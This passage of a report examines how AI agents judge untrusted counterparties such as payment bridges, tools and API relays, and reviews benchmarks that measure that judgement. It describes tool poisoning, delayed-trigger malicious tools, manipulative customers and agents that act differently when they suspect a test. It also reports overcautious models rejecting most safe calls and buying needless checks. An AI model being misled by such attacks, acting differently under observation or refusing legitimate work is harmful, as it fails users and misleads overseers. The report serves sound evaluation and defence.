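Governments have mainly advised organisations to limit what their agents can do. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced guidance on adopting agents, issued jointly with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the guidance's main topics include managing third-party components and the secure design, development, deployment and operation of agents. The version on the Canadian government's site, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), describes agents as suited to repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks.

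In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to use sandboxes, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). These measures limit the harm from a malicious tool even if no one recognised it as malicious beforehand.

Another common safeguard is to have a person approve the riskiest actions. Mao and colleagues describe a supervised level of autonomy in which an agent makes pre-approved types of payment within strict limits and people decide the exceptions. A person can make checks that the agent may not be able to, such as phoning the company that runs the bridge or asking a colleague who has used it.

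Human approval is much less useful if the person sees only a summary, as in the first tool-poisoning demonstration. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that reading long records of an agent's reasoning and switching between tasks make it hard for people to spot errors reliably.

Too many requests can also cause approval fatigue, in which people start approving without looking. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a reviewer will see about 999 honest payments for each fraudulent one. Some people avoid the interruptions altogether, and most of the coding sessions that passed through the decoy API relays ran without approval. An owner can reduce requests by requiring approval only for new recipients, unusually large payments and irreversible actions.

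### What caution costs

Each safeguard also hinders honest business. A 48-hour delay on changes to a bridge, for example, may hold up an urgent repair. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests skipping the full procedure for small, routine tasks, because negotiating and checking can take more effort than the task is worth.

False refusals can be expensive over time even if each one is reasonable. A company that makes 1,000 transfers a year and never tries the cheaper bridge gives up $5,000 a year if that bridge is honest. The bridge also never builds a record with the company. If every agent waits for others to go first, established providers keep the business whether or not they are better, and have less reason to lower their prices.

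If cautious agents all choose the same established bridge, its pool grows and becomes more attractive to thieves, which can make the eventual losses larger. *Intelligent AI Delegation* makes a similar point, that relying on too few providers lets one failure affect many customers at once.

Chishti and colleagues suggest three ways to give newcomers a start: larger stakes, work in a sandbox, and demonstration tasks. They leave the right balance to future research. Larger stakes favour newcomers who already have money, while demonstration tasks have the usual weakness of trials. AgentValve lets a new provider pay a fee to one of the system's trusted starting participants in return for a limited amount of initial trust. The fee discourages throwaway identities and the limit protects customers, but honest newcomers still have to pay because others are dishonest. An agent's owner could also set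 aside a small budget for trying newcomers and treat any loss as the cost of finding better providers.

### Why data are different from money

These methods work better for money than for data. An agent that sends $1,000 through a bridge knows it can lose at most $1,000 on that payment. If the money disappears, the agent usually finds out and can stop sending more. Someone may also recover or refund the money.

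An agent that sends a customer list to a stranger may never learn that the stranger copied it. The stranger can keep the list and sell it several times. An emergency stop doesn't help once the list has been sent, and compensation might cover some of the cost but can't make the buyers forget what they have read.

Limiting the amount of data doesn't necessarily limit the harm, because even a short string of characters can be the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Sending data in instalments offers little protection either, since the agent can't see whether the stranger has misused one instalment before the next is due. A trial with made-up data is safer, but it shows little about what the stranger would do with real data.

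The agent therefore has to set the limit before it sends anything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends granting access only to what a task needs, such as certain rows of a database, and only for as long as the task needs it. An agent that passes part of a job to another agent should pass on only the permissions for that part. A password that expires in an hour is much less dangerous to leak than a permanent one. The owner can cancel either password, but nobody can take back a medical history once it has been shared.

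An agent can sometimes avoid sharing the data at all. Some cryptographic methods let a service compute on encrypted data, and others let it prove a fact about data without revealing them. Both require much more computing. Chishti and colleagues note that another method, adding random noise to protect privacy, makes the results harder to verify. Where none of these methods is practical, evidence good enough to justify sending a $50 payment may be far too weak to justify sharing a confidential file, even if the service costs the same.

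## How can an agent's judgement of strangers be tested?

Before relying on an agent to decide how much to risk on a stranger, its owner needs to know how good its judgement is. Good judgement requires the agent to ask for evidence that could change its decision, work out how far that evidence should move its estimate of the stranger's trustworthiness, and act in a way that suits the stakes. A test that records only how the deal turned out can't measure these three skills separately, because a careless agent also does well when the stranger is honest.

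### Asking, weighing and acting

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a language model works with unreliable partners, such as advisers or colleagues who each do part of a job. The model makes three decisions in a row, and at each one it might choose between delegating a task, paying for a check and doing the work itself. Because the prompt states how the partners behave and what everything costs, Chu and Huang could calculate the cheapest choice at every point, taking into account the value of anything the model would learn for later decisions.

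The seven models chose the cheapest action in 81% to 99% of decisions on average. GPT-5.6 Sol got all three decisions right in 314 of the scenarios. The others did so in at most 82%, and many of their mistakes came from checking too much. In 32 scenarios, testing a partner cost more than it was worth, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by less than 0.05. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have been worthless even if they had been free, because the results could not have improved any later decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 also skipped 8 of 42 tests that were worth buying.

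Models could also react to evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. In one scenario, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure, so they paid for too much protection in both cases.

In 24 scenarios, the researchers also gave the models the correct probabilities, so the models only had to decide what to do. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones. Similarly, agents in the negotiation game identified the saboteur but still failed to reach a deal.

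The partners in these scenarios are mostly fallible rather than malicious, and the prompt describes how they behave. A high score therefore shows that a model can reason about trust when it has been told how its partners behave. An agent dealing with an unfamiliar bridge has no such description.

### Why honest parties have to be in the test

If a test contains only attacks, an agent that refuses everyone gets a perfect score. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pairing harmful cases with safe ones. In each of its benchmark's 1,970 episodes, an agent tries a tool three times and then has to accept or reject a final call to it. A malicious tool behaves plausibly during the trial and does harm only if the final call meets hidden conditions. The matched safe call looks similar but keeps the safeguards in place.

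If M is the percentage of harmful calls accepted and H the percentage of safe calls rejected, the score is

max(0, 100 − 2M − 1.5H)

An agent scores zero if it accepts every call or rejects every call. GPT-5.4, which judged the calls without special training, blocked 77.8% of the harmful ones but also 80.4% of the safe ones. A call it accepted was therefore slightly more likely to be harmful than one it rejected. A test containing only attacks would have missed the rejected safe calls and made GPT-5.4's performance look respectable.

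The best system, a small model trained on the benchmark, accepted 4.2% of harmful calls and rejected 5.0% of safe ones, for a score of about 84. When the researchers tried their method on unfamiliar kinds of tools, the score dropped to 57 because the method rejected about a quarter of the safe calls. It accepted only 2.4% of the harmful ones, so a test with no safe calls would have shown an improvement.

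The formula counts a wrongful acceptance as only a third worse than a wrongful rejection. Yan and colleagues also tried other weights, which made a wrongful acceptance up to about 2.3 times as bad, and the main ranking did not change. For the unfamiliar bridge, though, a wrongful acceptance costs 200 times as much as a wrongful rejection. An owner would do better to take the two error rates, which the paper also reports, and weight them by their own costs.

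*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that works for a shop. The stranger is a customer who tries to talk the agent into something the shop's policy forbids. A language model plays the customer and changes its approach when the agent resists. The agent earns credit for a safe refusal in proportion to its success on matched honest requests, so if it refuses an attack but completes only half of those requests, it gets half the credit.

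In one version, the customer first completes an unrelated honest task and then attacks in the same conversation. This raised the failure rate by a further 17% on average across six models. The result suggests that agents are vulnerable to customers who behave honestly at first and then cheat, though the benchmark also counts an agent as failing if it resists the attack but then refuses help that the policy allows. Two defences reduced failures by only 8% to 9% on average and did not consistently improve the paired score.

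Other tests count only some of these errors. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated market in which 152 of 576 suppliers are scammers, ranks agents' fraud avoidance by the share of their spending that goes to scammers. This measure does not count the honest suppliers they turn away. In *ScamWorld* (2026), which tests web agents against online fraud, requests to pay outside the checkout deceived models in 10% to 39% of cases, depending on the model.

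### What a flag means when most strangers are honest

A test that counts both missed malicious parties and wrongly flagged honest ones can still mislead an owner if its proportion of malicious parties is far higher than the agent will meet. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 parties an agent meets are malicious, and that a check catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 7% of the rest. It flags 18 malicious parties and about 69 honest ones, so only about 21% of the flagged parties are malicious.

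In a test with 500 malicious parties and 500 honest ones, the same check would flag 450 malicious parties and 35 honest ones, so 93% of its flags would be correct. This percentage is higher than in the first case because a larger share of the parties are malicious, not because the check is better.

The share of correct decisions can also be misleading. The table shows what happens if the agent uses each of the 1,000 parties once, saving $5 with an honest one and losing $1,000 to a malicious one.

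| Policy | Correct decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust everyone | 98% | Loses $15,100 |
| Refuse everyone | 2% | $0 |
| Trust only parties that pass the check | 93% | Gains about $2,560 |

Trusting everyone is the most accurate policy and the most expensive. The check makes more mistakes, but most of them cost $5 each.

A party that passes the check has odds of about 456 to 1 of being honest, above the 200 to 1 that the agent needs. A flagged party has odds of nearly 4 to 1, so the agent should refuse it even though it is probably honest. If the agent had only $10 to lose for the same $5 saving, it would need odds of 2 to 1 and should deal with flagged parties too.

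### Scoring the agent's probabilities

If an agent states how likely each party is to be honest, its owner can apply different thresholds to different deals, provided the probabilities are calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that about 90% of the parties the agent calls 90% likely to be honest are in fact honest.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures the accuracy of stated probabilities. For each party, the tester subtracts 1 from the stated probability of honesty if the party was honest, or 0 if it was not, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Suppose three agents assess the same ten bridges, nine of which are honest.

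| Agent | Probability given to each honest bridge | Probability given to the dishonest bridge | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| B | 99% | 99% | 0.098 |
| C | 97% | 30% | 0.010 |

Agent A is calibrated but can't tell the bridges apart. Agent B can't either, and it scores slightly worse because it is overconfident. Agent C scores much better because it gave the dishonest bridge a low probability.

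The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent can't expect to improve its score by stating something other than what it believes. If it believes p and states s, its expected score is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²

An agent's expected Brier score is lowest, and therefore best, when it states the probability it actually believes. If it believes 90%, its expected score is 0.09 for stating 90%, 0.10 for stating 100% and 0.25 for stating 50%.

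In high-stakes decisions, the score can barely distinguish between answers that lead to opposite choices. If a bridge is honest, stating a 99% probability of honesty adds 0.0001 to the total, and stating 99.9% adds 0.000001. But the threshold for the unfamiliar bridge is 99.5%, so the agent would refuse it at 99% and accept it at 99.9%. Confirming calibration at that level also takes a lot of data, just as ruling out a failure rate of 0.5% takes about 600 clean transfers. The 2026 tests described in this section score choices or ratings instead of stated probabilities of honesty, so they do not measure calibration in this sense.

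### A language model that inspects bridges

The study by Ahmadvand and colleagues includes the published test closest to the decision about the unfamiliar bridge. They built ordinary programs that score bridges on their rubric, as well as an analyser based on a language model. Each ordinary program looks for settings where one type of bridge keeps them, and may miss a setting kept anywhere else. The language model can read the code of a bridge that is new to it and trace who has the power to change the bridge.

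The design separates gathering facts from scoring them:

1. The model receives the addresses of the bridge's contracts, the rubric and general instructions for finding facts, such as how to tell an account with one key from an account that needs several.
2. It asks to read the contracts as they stood at a fixed moment. An ordinary program, called the host, carries out each reading and records it under a number.
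3. The model submits facts and cites the readings behind them. The host rejects any fact that the readings do not support. If the model reports that something is absent or that a list is complete, another model has to review the evidence.
4. The host turns the accepted facts into scores from 1 to 5 using fixed rules.

The model never chooses a score, so the same facts produce the same result whichever model found them. A bridge operator who planted flattering text in the code might distract the model, but the text could not change how the host scores the facts. The weakness is that the model may fail to look for a fact. The host requires certain readings for each question, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

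On 37 live routes, the model gave the same answer as the ordinary programs on 507 of 536 questions, or 94.6%. Both gave a score from 1 to 5 in 515 cases, and 501 of those scores matched. The most dangerous disagreement for a customer would be a high score for a bad setting. Of the 178 answers that the ordinary programs scored 1, the model also scored 176 as 1, but it scored one as 4 and one as 5.

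The model and the ordinary programs could make the same mistake, so their agreement does not show that they are accurate. The researchers had also developed the analyser on these bridges, which makes a high rate of agreement less impressive than it would be on new ones.

The evidence checks were tested on 183 facts that the host had accepted and on a false copy of each, made by changing one detail, such as a value or the contract it came from. The checks rejected all the false copies and accepted all the originals, which shows that they weren't simply rejecting everything. This is good evidence that the model can't include an invented reading in the assessment, but the test did not measure whether the model had overlooked something.

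The researchers also repeated 135 assessments about three weeks later, using programs that the model had written from its first investigation. In 133 cases, the programs reproduced the earlier result without calling the model. In the other two, the bridge had changed, so the program correctly sent the question back to the model. An owner could therefore repeat the check often, but doing so would also repeat any mistake in the original.

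### What eight past thefts can show

The researchers then gave the model the contract addresses of eight bridges that thieves had robbed, and had it read the blockchain as it stood before each theft. They withheld the bridges' names and types, and had used no bridges of those types in development. In all eight cases, the model named a weakness that the attacker had used. Four of these weaknesses were missing rate limits, and the other four were weak controls over who could change the bridge, release money or mint tokens.

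Eight cases is a small sample. An analyser that found the right weakness only 69% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all eight right.

The model's training data may also have included reports of the thefts. Ahmadvand and colleagues do not name the model or say when its training data end. Withholding the bridge's name is only a partial safeguard, because reports of bridge thefts often print the contract addresses. The model had to support each fact with a reading, so it could not simply repeat a report from its training data, but such a report could have guided its search. Testing it on thefts that happened after its training ended would remove this doubt.

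A larger problem is that thieves had robbed all eight bridges. An analyser that reported a missing rate limit and weak controls on every bridge would also have scored eight out of eight. Weak settings are also common on bridges that operate normally. Because the test included no bridges that had escaped robbery, it can't show how often the analyser raises false alarms, or how much more an agent should trust a bridge that the analyser finds sound.

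### Predicting whom people trust

An agent can often judge a stranger by other people's ratings as well as by technical facts. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, reason about networks of ratings.

The first set of tests used small invented networks, typically of five people. For example, if Ann trusts Bob at level 4 and Bob trusts Carol at level 2, the expected answer for Ann's trust in Carol is 2, the lowest level in the chain. Other questions covered changes over time, trust that runs in only one direction, several chains between the same people, and trust that applies to one subject but not another. With the best prompts, models answered at least 97% of each type of question correctly.

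This is less impressive than it looks, because the best prompts explained the rules. On the weakest-link questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 5% without an explanation and 100% with one. Random guessing would have scored 20%, so without the explanation the model was presumably applying some other rule consistently. The weakest-link rule is only one reasonable convention, so a model that averages the ratings has not necessarily misunderstood trust.

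The second set used real ratings from five networks. The model received part of the network and three solved examples, then predicted how one member had rated another. DeepSeek-V3 predicted 88% of ratings correctly on Epinions, a consumer review site, and 85% and 67% on two networks with four levels of trust. Specialised programs trained on most of the ratings scored about the same on Epinions and better on the other two.

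The two networks of Bitcoin traders are the most relevant to an agent dealing with strangers. At least 90% of their ratings express trust, so a model could be right at least 90% of the time by always predicting trust. Wang and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on trust ratings and its accuracy on distrust ratings. Guessing scores 50%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 65% on one network and 59% on the other, close to the best trained programs but not far above chance.

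False ratings made the predictions worse. When the researchers reversed 30% of the ratings around each pair of traders, DeepSeek-V3's score on a related measure fell from 61 by about 11 points. When the false ratings also looked recent, the score fell by 22 points. Discarding sudden bursts of new ratings, along with two other precautions, recovered about 15 of those 22 points.

The ratings are public, so the models may have been trained on them. The researchers checked this by renumbering all the members of the three networks without dates and, separately, by telling the model which network the data came from. Neither change consistently affected DeepSeek-V3's results. The models could recall general facts about the networks but not individual ratings, so memory probably explains little of their success.

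These tests treat another person's opinion of a trader as the correct answer, whether or not the trader went on to cheat anyone. A model that predicted every rating perfectly would reproduce the raters' mistakes and any fake ratings. The tests on real ratings used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

### Four ways to build a test

The published tests find out who deserved trust in different ways, and each way has costs.

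| Design | Example | How testers know the right answer | Realism | Honest parties | Do opponents adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Eight robbed bridges | Thefts that took place | Real services, though the model may remember them | None in this example | No |
| Decoys | Credentials planted with API relays | Someone uses the decoy | Real services and real thieves | Probably most of the relays, but testers can't confirm which | Yes, if operators recognise the decoy |
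| Simulated markets | BazaarBench | The simulator records who owns what | Invented goods and no real money | Yes, though they also make mistakes | Yes, sellers respond to buyers |
| Sandboxes | Tests by Yan and colleagues and Hashemi Rad and colleagues | Researchers decide which requests are harmful | Working tools with invented tasks | Yes, matched to the attacks | Only in the test by Hashemi Rad and colleagues |

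Decoys differ from the other designs because they reveal what the strangers do, not how well an agent judges them.

Sandboxes give the clearest answers because researchers write both sides, but this also creates a risk. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, raises the problem of one author writing both the attacks and the detector. The detector may then succeed by recognising the author's habits. The paper cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a program could tell which collection a photograph came from, although all the collections were meant to represent the same visual world. Yan and colleagues tried to limit such clues by having two people inspect 1,753 pairs of harmful and safe cases. The two agreed on whether to keep a pair 94.7% of the time, and the researchers revised or excluded doubtful pairs.

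Fixed attacks also go out of date. A developer can train an agent to resist every attack in a published collection, but a real cheat will try something else after the first refusal. Opponents that adapt are more realistic, but they make results harder to compare because each agent faces a different conversation. A weak model playing the opponent may also make the agent look stronger than it is.

An agent may behave differently if it suspects a test. Chu and Huang's worked example begins by telling the model that the task is simulated, and a model could also guess this from invented company names or a shop with very few products. If suspicion makes the model more careful, its error rate will be lower in the test than in real use. An API relay that behaves well only for its first 50 requests can make a short test misleading in the same way. Harmless decoys in live services are harder to recognise,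 but they give the tester less control over what happens, and the tester may not know which of the other parties are honest.
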